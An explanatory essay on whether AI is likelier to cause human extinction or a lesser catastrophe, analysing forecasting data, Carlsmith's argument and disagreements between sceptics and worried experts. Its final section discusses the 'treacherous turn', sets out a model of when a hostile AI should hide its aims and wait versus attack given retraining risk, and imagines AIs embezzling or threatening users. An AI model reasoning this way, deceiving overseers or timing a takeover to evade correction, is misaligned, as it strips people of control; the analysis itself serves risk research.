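# Extinction or a lesser catastrophe from AI: which is more plausible, and the dispute over motivated reasoning

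## The claim and the terms it depends on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. People who discuss it usually mean the danger of either misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, for instance to design a new pathogen, or misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. The gravest worries about misaligned AI concern superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

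Killing a billion people seems much easier than killing eight billion. A war or plague could reach every large city without reaching an Antarctic research station, a submarine at sea, or the few peoples who live apart from the rest of the world. Yet many people who expect disaster from AI talk mainly about extinction, and some say they can hardly describe a believable disaster that kills most people and then stops. Critics find this backwards, and a few explain it by saying that extinction, being sudden and total, is in a way more comfortable to believe in than slow, partial harm like that from climate change.

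In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the newcomer's intuition a more rigorous form. They point out that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain more than how extreme harm begins. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so the argument must also show why nobody manages to intervene, why no group survives, and why survivors fail to adapt. Each step needs its own evidence, and each added step can only lower the probability of the whole chain.

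People can worry most about an outcome they don't consider the most likely, which explains part of the puzzle. A person who gives extinction a 1% chance and a lesser catastrophe a 10% chance may still worry mainly about extinction, because it is so much worse. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the usual argument for this ranking, which is that humanity cannot learn from a mistake it does not recover from. The dispute is with people who also think extinction is more likely, and whether they are right depends a good deal on what "extinction" and "lesser catastrophe" mean.

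### Catastrophe, extinction and takeover

A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, at present more than 800 million people, within five years. Forecasters conventionally use this threshold, for example in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), a set of questions about global disasters on a public forecasting website. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the series' creator, counts any fall in the human population of at least 10% in five years or less as a catastrophe.

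This is a very high bar. Grey and Segerie list the 1918 influenza, with 50 to 100 million deaths, among historical catastrophes, but they count people affected as well as people killed. About 1.8 billion people were alive in 1918, so the influenza killed roughly 3% to 6% of humanity. Their other example, the Black Death, killed a third of Europe, but those deaths alone would have reached the threshold only if at least 30% of humanity had lived there.

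Legislators apply the word "catastrophic" to far smaller events. California's SB 53, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's 2026 text of the RAISE Act gives the same figures. An accident could therefore meet the legal threshold in both states with one sixteen-millionth of the deaths that the forecasters' threshold requires.

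Extinction is the death of all humans. Some forecasters use a proxy, such as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Metaculus questions have a looser category, near-extinction, which is a catastrophe that also cuts the population by at least 95% within 25 years. At today's population, that could leave up to about 400 million people alive, more than now live in the United States. A forecast of near-extinction is therefore not quite a forecast of extinction, and the difference matters to anyone who doubts that the last few survivors would die.

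An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways this loss could happen without extinction. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or people might permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes, even while they live in material comfort. On their account, a catastrophe is non-existential only if humans survive, keep or can rebuild a working civilisation, and keep or can regain control of their affairs.

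An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, whether or not people survive. The following invented cases show which outcomes each term covers.

| Case | Catastrophe | Extinction | Existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 20% of humanity in two years and societies recover | Yes | No | No |
| A nuclear war kills half of humanity and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No |
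| AI systems take over, kill 30% of humanity and rule the rest for good | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems take over for good without killing anyone | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems take over and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the pandemic killed the same 20% at an even rate over twenty years, only about 5% would die in any five-year period, so it would not count as a catastrophe. Almost no death toll would make the nuclear war existential, provided that the survivors recover. Grey and Segerie note that writers on the subject consider an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely improbable.

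Takeovers with survivors cause the most confusion. One reply to predictions of extinction is that an AI might spare some people, out of slight concern for them or because it has no reason to hunt down the last few. If that is right, extinction is less likely, but a *recoverable* disaster is no more likely, since people who live forever under the rule of AI systems have not recovered. Nobody would stop the survivors of a nuclear war from rebuilding, whereas the AI systems would stop the survivors of a takeover. A takeover with survivors is therefore an existential catastrophe, even though humanity is not extinct.

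Some studies draw the line elsewhere. *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* reports the definition that one forecasting project adopted after consulting some of the people most worried about AI. It covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", meaning a world economy of under $1 trillion a year, or a population of under one million, for at least a million years. The project would not have counted a takeover that left billions of people alive in a large economy, because the economy and population would stay above both thresholds, but most people who fear such a takeover would call it existential.

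### Three claims, often run together

Someone who says that AI is more likely to kill everyone than to kill a great many people may mean any of these:

(a) Extinction is likelier than a non-existential catastrophe.

(b) Once an AI catastrophe happens, extinction is likelier than it would be after a nuclear or biological catastrophe.

(c) Misaligned AI in particular produces few partial disasters.

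Claim (b) is the most modest, because it only compares AI with other dangers. It could hold if one in five AI catastrophes ended in extinction, compared with one in fifty nuclear wars, even though most AI catastrophes would then stop short of extinction. Since (b) could be true even if (a) is false, an argument against (a) does not refute (b), and a defender of (a) has to show more than (b).

Claim (c) is about one kind of cause. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it a well-known form in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), which asked for examples of a warning shot, meaning a visible but non-existential AI failure that leads people to take the larger risk seriously. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to seize the world and gets only as far as North Korea before people stop it. Kokotajlo thought such stories implausible because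 he saw only a "very narrow range" of ability between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one too strong to fail.

How much (c) rules out depends on the size of the disaster. A commenter replied to Kokotajlo that the range may well be narrow if the AI has to seize a country, but not if it only has to kill a lot of people or scare those who hear about it. The commenter expected plenty of smaller failures, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, early arguments about AI safety commonly assumed there would be no warning shots, but that assumption now looks weaker. Such failures count against the broad version of (c), on which misaligned AI shows almost no visible trouble before the end. They are much weaker evidence against the narrow version, on which misaligned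 AI rarely causes a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity but not all of it.

Claim (c) also doesn't imply (a) by itself. If misaligned AI systems either did little harm or took over completely, partial disasters caused by misaligned AI would be rare, so (c) would be true. But extinction might also be rare, if the systems that took over left people alive. Misuse matters too, because a terrorist group with an engineered virus could kill hundreds of millions of people without any AI having aims of its own. Many such attacks could make (a) false while (c) stayed true.

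### What to compare with what

Forecasters usually publish a probability of catastrophe next to a probability of extinction, and the catastrophe figure includes extinction. Even a slow extinction meets the threshold of a 10% fall in population within five years, because a population that dwindles over centuries still has a last five years, in which everyone then alive dies. The probability of catastrophe therefore cannot be lower than the probability of extinction, and a forecaster who gives catastrophe the higher number may still think extinction is more likely than a lesser disaster.

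Similarly, every runner who finishes a marathon must first reach the tenth kilometre, so at least as many reach that point as finish, but most who reach it do finish. The newcomer is right that at least a billion deaths is at least as probable as eight billion, but how often a disaster that has already killed a billion people stops there is a separate question.

The figure to set against extinction is therefore the remainder, P(catastrophe) − P(extinction), which is the probability of a catastrophe that leaves survivors. A related number, the extinction share, allows comparisons between causes:

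extinction share = P(extinction from a cause) ÷ P(catastrophe from that cause)

A hypothetical forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and a 4% chance of causing extinction. The 10% includes the 4%, so the extinction share is 40% and the chance of a lesser catastrophe is 6%. This forecaster therefore thinks a lesser catastrophe is one and a half times as likely as extinction. Comparing 10% with 4% would wrongly give two and a half times, because it counts extinction in both figures.

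Even the 6% overstates the probability of recoverable disasters. Suppose half of it consists of takeovers that kill more than 10% of humanity and leave the rest permanently powerless. Non-existential catastrophes then get only 3%, which is less than extinction gets, so claim (a) is true for AI even though the extinction share is below one half. A share above one half is enough to make (a) true, since everything else combined is then less likely than extinction. A lower share leaves (a) undecided until the forecaster says how much of the remaining probability is for catastrophes that leave the survivors free.

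Suppose the same forecaster gives nuclear war an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.2% chance of causing extinction. Nuclear war's extinction share is then 2.5%, a sixteenth of the share for AI, so (b) holds easily. But if we ignore any overlap between the two causes, their combined chance of causing a catastrophe with survivors is 13.8%, compared with 4.2% for extinction. The forecaster could say without contradiction that AI is by far the most likely cause of extinction and that the next catastrophe will probably leave most people alive.

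Metaculus asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The site's forecasters have put the probability at a little under half. This is an estimate of the extinction share, except that it counts near-extinction as extinction.

### Two patterns of disaster size

The arithmetic depends on how the sizes of disasters are distributed, which is disputed. In familiar fields, small disasters far outnumber large ones. Most disease outbreaks end after a few cases, a few become epidemics, and very few spread worldwide. Border clashes are much more common than world wars. Suppose, roughly, that disasters at least ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. Then one in ten disasters that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everybody, an extinction share of 10%. The true share would probably be lower, because the last people alive are the hardest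 to reach.

Someone who has this pattern in mind will expect AI to fail in small ways long before it fails in a large one. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning*, a question on the forum LessWrong, where people have argued about AI risk for many years, imagines an AI's plan going badly and killing "only" 100,000 people, which would frighten the world into caution. That is a fair expectation if AI is like epidemics. (It would also be an event some eight thousand times smaller than a catastrophe.)

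Those who hold (c) instead expect a chart of probability against death toll to have two peaks. Most of the probability would be at the low end, where AI systems work tolerably well or fail in minor ways, and most of the rest would be at the high end, with little in between. Their main reason is that a capable AI with hostile aims would wait to act until it could win. The position of the high peak also depends on what the winning AI systems do. If they spared most people, there would be no peak at extinction.

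People easily confuse this two-peaked claim with another one, about how good the future will be. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* disputes what it treats as the standard, very simplified version, in which people either learn to give a powerful AI the right aims and get something close to utopia, or fail and all die. A future in which a pandemic killed 20% of humanity, followed by a full recovery, could still rank near the top in value, while one with a bloodless and permanent takeover would rank near the bottom. So a person can be quite sure that the long-run future will be either very good or ruined and still expect several catastrophes on the way. Arguments for two peaks in value therefore lend (a) much less support than they seem to.

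There is no obvious reason to expect misuse to follow the two-peaked pattern. People who use AI to make weapons or attack power grids vary in skill and aims, much as attackers did before AI, and few of them want to kill everyone. The extinction share for AI as a whole is therefore an average across different causes. Two forecasters who agree completely about what a misaligned superintelligence would do can still arrive at very different shares because one expects more of the danger to come from misuse.

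## What forecasters say about extinction and lesser catastrophes

Metaculus' Ragnarök questions apply the same two thresholds to several causes of catastrophe, so they test claims (a) and (b) fairly directly. In September 2023 the creator of the series collected the site's forecasts for the years up to 2100, using a version that gives more weight to people with good track records. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those forecasts.

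| Cause | Catastrophe | Near-extinction | Extinction share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% | 2.77% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% | 2.80% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% | 1.45% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% | 9% | 1.39% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.01% |

On these figures, an AI catastrophe had slightly more than a 50% chance of nearly wiping out humanity, compared with about 2% for a nuclear catastrophe and 5% for one caused by an engineered pathogen. This strongly supports (b), the claim that an AI catastrophe is more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear or biological one.

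The forecasts give less support to claim (a), that extinction is more likely than a non-existential catastrophe. For AI alone, the claim holds narrowly, and only if near-extinction counts as extinction. But near-extinction from all the causes in the table adds up to about 3.7%, while lesser catastrophes from the same causes add up to 8.4%, and the forecasters gave natural pandemics another 0.6%. By these forecasts, a catastrophe short of near-extinction is therefore more than twice as likely as near-extinction.

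The 50% for nanotechnology means very little, because both probabilities are so small that the share before rounding could be anywhere between 20% and 100%.

Metaculus forecasters also seem to think that near-extinction would usually leave some people alive. On another question, they put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 0.3%, about a twelfth of the 3.7%. Different people answer different questions, so the exact ratio is not very reliable, but if it held for AI, the share of AI catastrophes that killed everyone would be closer to 5% than to 55%.

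### A falling estimate

Metaculus forecasters have also estimated AI's extinction share directly, again using near-extinction as a stand-in for extinction. In about October 2024 the median answer was 68%, from 226 forecasters. The figure was 57% when the count reached 230. By about August 2025 it had fallen to 22%, according to the related forecasts listed beside Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), the question that opens the series. A figure of 30%, from 309 forecasters, is probably the most recent.

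Only four new forecasters joined as the forecast fell from 68% to 57%. Even if all four had answered 0%, a plain average would have fallen only from 60% to 59%, but the published average fell to 55.5%. So earlier forecasters must have changed their answers, or Metaculus must have given newer answers extra weight. Either way, the group is small and its forecast is unstable.

The fall is large enough to reverse the verdict on (a) for AI. In October 2024 the community gave a 30% chance of some catastrophe by 2100 and a 37% chance that AI would be the cause. With the 68%, that works out at 7.5% for near-extinction by AI and 3.6% for a lesser AI catastrophe. By August 2025 the chance of some catastrophe had risen to 35%. AI's part in it has drifted down as more people answered, from 35% on Metaculus with 368 forecasters to 28% on Metaculus with 410 and 25% on Metaculus with 468. If we take the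 28%, near-extinction by AI comes to 2.2% and a lesser AI catastrophe to 7.6%. In under a year, near-extinction went from twice as likely as the lesser disaster to less than a third as likely. (These are answers from the whole community, without extra weight for good track records, so their level is not comparable with the 2023 table.)

Claim (b) still held after the figure for AI fell. In the autumn of 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the corresponding figure at 5% for a nuclear catastrophe and 8% for a biological one, well below even the 22% for AI. But AI no longer stands out from everything else. In August 2025 the forecasters gave 23.9% to catastrophes from unspecified "other" risks.

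### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Anyone can join Metaculus and answer a question in a minute. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, took more work. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants worked through four stages, revised their forecasts in teams, and could win prizes for well-argued reasons as well as for accuracy.

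The tournament used the usual threshold for a catastrophe but counted an event as extinction only if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. This is far stricter than Metaculus' 95% threshold, and the shares are lower, as expected. The probabilities below are each group's median for the period up to 2100.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
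| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 1.75% |
| AI, experts on AI | 12% | 3% | 25% | 9% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 1% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts thought extinction by AI eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and that months of argument did not materially change either group's view. The two groups nearly agreed, however, on the extinction share, meaning the fraction of the risk of AI catastrophe that is risk of extinction. In both groups' median forecasts, an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors is at least three times as likely as extinction by AI. The superforecasters' extinction share for AI is still about ten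 times their share for nuclear war.

The share also grows with time. The superforecasters' medians imply a share of 1% for the period up to 2030, 4% up to 2050 and 18% up to 2100. For the experts, the shares are 6%, 22% and 25%. That is roughly what one would expect if early AI systems could help to kill a great many people but only later ones could help to kill everyone. However, the early probabilities are extremely small (the superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 one chance in ten thousand), so the pattern is weak evidence.

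Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what anybody believes. Take three imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Second | 3% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Third | 4% | 3% | 75% |

Two of the three forecasters expect a catastrophe, if one happens, to end in extinction. The medians suggest instead that the group expects survivors, because the median for extinction (0.9%) is only 30% of the median for catastrophe (3%). Checking whether something similar happened in the tournament would require each participant's answers to both questions.

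Scott Alexander, who had estimated a 33% chance of extinction by AI, tried to explain the participants' forecasts on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Doubts about whether very capable AI would arrive could explain their low estimates for catastrophe, but not why their estimates for extinction were even lower. He reasoned that they must have expected AI to kill many people but not everyone. Alexander suggested three ways this could happen: humans fight a war with the AI and win, the AI causes a catastrophe but isn't capable enough to do more (for example, it helps terrorists build a biological weapon), or the AI defeats humanity and lets some people live. Humanity could usually recover from the first two. The third is an AI takeover, and therefore an existential catastrophe, but the tournament classified it with the lesser ones.

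The AI figures call for some caution. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, as saying that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and that 59 questions spread the discussion too thin. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT was released, though when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most of them didn't want to change their answers. The pathogen figures come from a single survey after the tournament, without the months of discussion, because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

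### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in 2021, estimates the probability of one path to disaster by 2070. It splits the path into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The paper concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their own strategic position.

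| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
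| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The running total after the fourth step is the probability of a very costly failure of any size. Subtracting the 5.4% probability of a failure that disempowers humanity leaves 8.1% for failures that people contain. On Carlsmith's numbers, a contained failure is about one and a half times as likely as an existential catastrophe. This looks like evidence against both (a) and (c), the claim that misaligned AI produces few partial disasters.

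It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the threshold for the fourth step is a dollar amount. AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage by wrecking financial markets or shutting down power grids without killing anywhere near 800 million people. If a quarter of the contained failures killed a tenth of humanity, failures that deadly would have a probability of 2%, and the existential outcome would be more than twice as likely.

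The other side of the comparison is also imprecise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates the argument, treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims, neither of which requires anyone to die. The 5% is therefore a probability of takeover and includes futures in which billions of people survive but are disempowered. It also excludes misuse, which would probably cause many of the partial disasters.

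Carlsmith treats the figures as rough. His total ranges from about 1% to about 40% with low and high guesses for the steps, and he later raised his own estimate to above 10%. To check whether the framing had biased him, he also tried a three-step version, which again gave about 5%. That version has no step for a trillion dollars of damage and so gives no estimate for a contained failure, which shows that the 8% is a by-product of how he divided the original argument.

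A much newer study has the same gap. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, and 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question with a median of 5%, and 90% of their answers fell between 0% and 70%.

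The 241 judgements aren't independent, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing. Those collections probably included earlier surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or the like. Kauk didn't ask about lesser catastrophes or nuclear war, so the answers can't settle (a) or (b). When the models had to name the most likely cause, 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI and almost none named malicious use. That fits the idea that misuse seldom ends in extinction, but the question assumed an existential outcome, so the answers don't show how often either cause would stop short of one.

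### Sceptics and worried experts

In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about both extinction and lesser disasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

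A survey then asked about more specific outcomes. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, a 3% chance that it would do so unintentionally, and a 0.5% chance that people would use it to do so. The sceptics gave 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Participants also estimated the chance that at least one of a wider set of bad outcomes would happen by 2100. These included extinction, a fall in the population to less than half its 2023 level, and a drop in people's ratings of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The worried group said 35% and the sceptics 7.6%.

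Adding medians, like dividing them, gives only a rough picture. The worried group's extinction figures add up to 15.5%, which leaves 19.5% for bad outcomes that people survive. So even people chosen for their worry about AI did not clearly rate extinction as more likely than all the milder outcomes combined. The sceptics' extinction figures add up to 0.06%, so nearly all of their 7.6% is for outcomes that people survive. Much of that involves no mass death, since the sceptics gave 4% to misuse that made people miserable, twice the worried group's figure.

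When the researchers asked the sceptics what they expected instead of extinction, one answer was a non-existential catastrophe in which AI brings down civilisation through mass deaths, war or economic disaster, but humanity recovers and then either controls AI or does without it. The sceptics thought a run of smaller disasters was unlikely soon, giving a 0.2% chance that AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. If that happened, they would raise their probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%.

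The disagreement was partly about how extinction could happen. Many sceptics thought it unlikely because killing every human quickly is so hard, and progress in lethal technology was among the developments that would most change their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried participants started from the many species of large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Someone who reasons from that example will expect a high extinction share, since humans often wiped out such animals without meaning to, while someone who reasons from wars and plagues will expect a low one.

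### Questions that nobody may live to settle

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about extinction, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. A good short-term record also doesn't help much in choosing whom to believe, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their beliefs about existential risk.

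Metaculus's scoring may give forecasters a reason to understate the risk of extinction. One user remarked, half-jokingly, that the best strategy on an extinction question is to give the lowest probability allowed, because you collect the points if humanity survives and nobody will care if it doesn't. The question about AI's extinction share resolves only if an AI catastrophe happens, and a forecaster who said 90% and was right would probably be dead. Any bias from this would push the share down, because forecasters who correctly predict survival are much more likely to be around for the scoring. But the questions run to the end of the century, and another commenter put the chance that the site would still exist, and that the user would be alive and interested in the points, at around one in ten thousand, so careless forecasts are probably a bigger problem than strategic ones.

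The tournament's organisers tried to avoid waiting until 2100 for results by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. This method can't expose an error that the whole group shares. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters scored better because they were predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social circle who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Extinction's share of the catastrophe risk also depends a good deal on which forecasters one trusts. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters gave medians of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a share of 5%, compared with 18% for the superforecasters as a whole. The share was 8% for the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, a group of only five people.

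Very small probabilities are also hard to state consistently. In surveys of the general public reported with the tournament, the median estimate of existential risk was either 5% or about one in 15 million, depending on the wording of the question. Superforecasters have more practice with numbers, but a share calculated from 0.01% and 0.8% is still much less reliable than one calculated from 3% and 12%.

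### How far the figures support each claim

None of these weaknesses seems large enough to overturn (b). AI's share was far higher than that of nuclear war or pathogens among weighted forecasters on Metaculus in 2023, among the superforecasters a year earlier, and in the ordinary Metaculus community even after its estimate had dropped by two thirds. To overturn (b), an error would have to inflate AI's share but not the other two. The most likely such error is that forecasters drift towards the middle of the scale when asked about AI, because they find it harder to picture how an AI disaster ends than how a nuclear war does. That could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap among people with so much practice at giving low probabilities.

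For AI alone, (a) depends on how many of the catastrophes with survivors would be existential. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% to extinction and 9% to catastrophes with survivors. Extinction would be likelier than a non-existential catastrophe only if more than two thirds of that 9% consisted of takeovers or collapses from which humanity never recovered. On the superforecasters' figures, the required share is nearly four fifths. Those shares are not absurd for someone who thinks that an AI able to kill a billion people could also keep power, but the tournament never asked participants to estimate them.

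Across all causes, (a) fails however one divides the catastrophes. The superforecasters put the chance of some catastrophe by 2100 at 9.05% and the chance of extinction at 1%. Even if every AI catastrophe with survivors were a permanent takeover, there would still be about a 6.3% chance of other catastrophes with survivors, almost all of it from wars, plagues and other disasters from which the survivors could recover.

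## Would a hostile AI wait until it could win?

The main argument for claim (c), that misaligned AI will cause few partial disasters, is that a hostile AI has good reason to behave well until it can win, because people can switch off or retrain one that reveals its aims too early. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such an AI stops pretending. If he is right, good behaviour in testing is poor evidence of good aims, because a hostile AI and a friendly one would behave alike for as long as people could still stop them.

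Applied to the size of disasters, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

(1) Few levels of ability lie between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one too strong to fail.

(2) An AI at one of those levels would know it, and would wait.

(3) So attempts to take over either don't happen or succeed.

In 2020, Kokotajlo gave both premises when he asked for examples of warning shots. He allowed one exception, an AI inside the narrow range that gambles on a small chance of success because it has little to gain from waiting. He put the probability of something like that at about 5%.

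The argument can survive without (1). A mutiny on a ship gathers strength gradually, as one sailor after another joins the plot, and for weeks the plotters may be strong enough to kill some officers but too weak to take the ship. The captain may still see nothing, because sailors who can judge their own strength keep quiet until they have the numbers. An AI would similarly need three abilities: to win, to deceive people, and to judge whether it would win. If it becomes good at deception and judgement before it becomes good enough to win, its first attempt will probably succeed, even if all three abilities improve slowly and the range in (1) is wide. So the argument doesn't need a sudden leap in ability, but it does need the abilities to arrive in the right order. (Plenty of real mutinies failed because somebody talked or the leaders misjudged the crew.)

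Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the strongest position. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence wouldn't make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last second. They also see no reason why damage should grow in proportion to ability, and point out that primates a tenth of the way to being human-like did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon.

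They conclude that any clear AI disaster will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Their example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that "decimates the population". Taken literally, "decimates" means killing one person in ten, the threshold for a catastrophe. So two of the best-known people who predict extinction also describe a partial catastrophe that could well happen first. Like other misuse, this counts against (a) but not (c), because the terrorist, not the AI, has the hostile aim.

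### When waiting pays

Premise (2) is a claim about a choice, and a simple model shows when it holds. Suppose that an AI cares only about taking over and gets one attempt. It should act now if

chance of success now > chance of lasting × chance of success later

"Lasting" here means that the AI still exists at the later date with its aims unchanged. If its developers delete it before then, it can't carry out the plan, and if they retrain it, it may no longer have those aims.

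| Success now | Success later | Chance of lasting | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 50% | 45% | Wait |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 45% | Wait |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 9% | Act now |
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 45% | Act now |

An AI with a 1% chance of winning now and a 90% chance later should wait unless its chance of lasting until then is below about 1.1%. Defenders of (c) have this case in mind, and their conclusion is hard to avoid here. In the third row, however, the AI has only a 10% chance of lasting, so waiting gives it a 9% chance of winning and acting now gives it 10%. It should act now, even though it will probably fail. So even a clever AI could attempt a takeover and fail if it is unlikely to last until its chances improve.

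The longer the AI has to wait, the lower its chance of lasting. If its developers have a one in five chance each month of replacing it or changing its aims, it has a 13% chance of lasting nine months and an 11% chance of lasting ten. If its chance of success now is 10%, it should wait nine months for a 90% chance, but not ten months. In the model, then, whether a hostile AI waits can depend on how often a company updates its products.

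The model leaves out what the AI gets if it never attacks. If its developers let it have some of what it wants, it risks losing that by attacking, so it will wait for better odds. An impatient AI will accept worse odds. An AI whose aim takes an hour to achieve has no reason to wait, because it loses nothing if it is switched off afterwards. The waiting argument therefore applies only to AI systems whose aims can be delayed, a condition its defenders rarely state.

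### Petty crime, bad judgement and retraining

The commenter who answered Kokotajlo predicted that AI systems would commit petty crimes long before any of them could take over, just as people steal from their employers without waiting until they can overthrow the government. The commenter gave only a 10% to 20% chance that the systems would all want to take over the world, in which case a failed attempt would be the only frightening thing anyone saw.

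One reply is that a patient AI would avoid such crimes because it wouldn't benefit from them. If it tricked a chief executive into handing over the company's money, the executive would shut it down and try to get the money back. But human embezzlers face much the same risk, and many of them steal anyway. A better reply is that AI systems will commit small crimes, but that these are weak evidence against the narrow version of (c), however many there are, because it concerns only disasters on the scale of a catastrophe.

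Another participant in the forum debate expected serious warnings but thought a failed takeover attempt was fairly unlikely. They estimated a 90% chance of crimes such as embezzlement by an AI in charge of a company, a 60% chance of major damage such as an AI secretly blowing up a building, and a 20% chance of a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates assumed that progress would be gradual and that the underlying problem would still be unsolved when AI systems could do such damage.

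Small crimes by AI systems could also make a later, more serious threat harder to recognize. The commenter who predicted these crimes expected developers to gradually eliminate the visible failures, until the only dangerous systems left were patient and treacherous. Incidents would then become rarer as AI systems became more capable, just as they would if developers had succeeded in making the systems safe.

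Another objection is that some AI systems will misjudge their chances. If a thousand hostile systems each have a 0.5% chance of attacking too early, and their decisions are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one does. The number of systems also affects how early the first attack comes. Suppose the systems need ten years to prepare, and their guesses average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest guess attacks first, so its attack is evidence about the rashest system rather than a typical one. The lowest of a thousand guesses will usually be under four years. With ten systems the lowest guess is typically about seven years, and with three it is a little over eight.

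The result depends heavily on whether the systems judge independently. Companies run many copies of a few models, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all thousand systems made the same judgement, the chance of a premature attack would fall back to 0.5%. If they were copies of ten models that judged independently, it would be about 5%.

An AI that thinks it is ready to attack six years too soon has probably misjudged much else about the world, so its attack is likely to be small and easy to stop. Killing 800 million people requires much of the competence needed to win. If a thousand systems each had a 0.5% chance of attacking prematurely, there would be five such attacks on average and a 99% chance of at least one. If one in a hundred of those attacks were that deadly, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 5%. Bad judgement therefore makes warning shots much more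 likely, but partial catastrophes remain uncommon.

In 2026 some writers on AI safety raised another objection, based on how companies now build AI. Companies retrain and replace their models frequently, so a hostile AI can't count on lasting, which in the model above gives it a reason to act early. The abilities of today's systems are also very uneven. A system might be excellent at finding security flaws but poor at predicting how people will react, and so attack with too much confidence.

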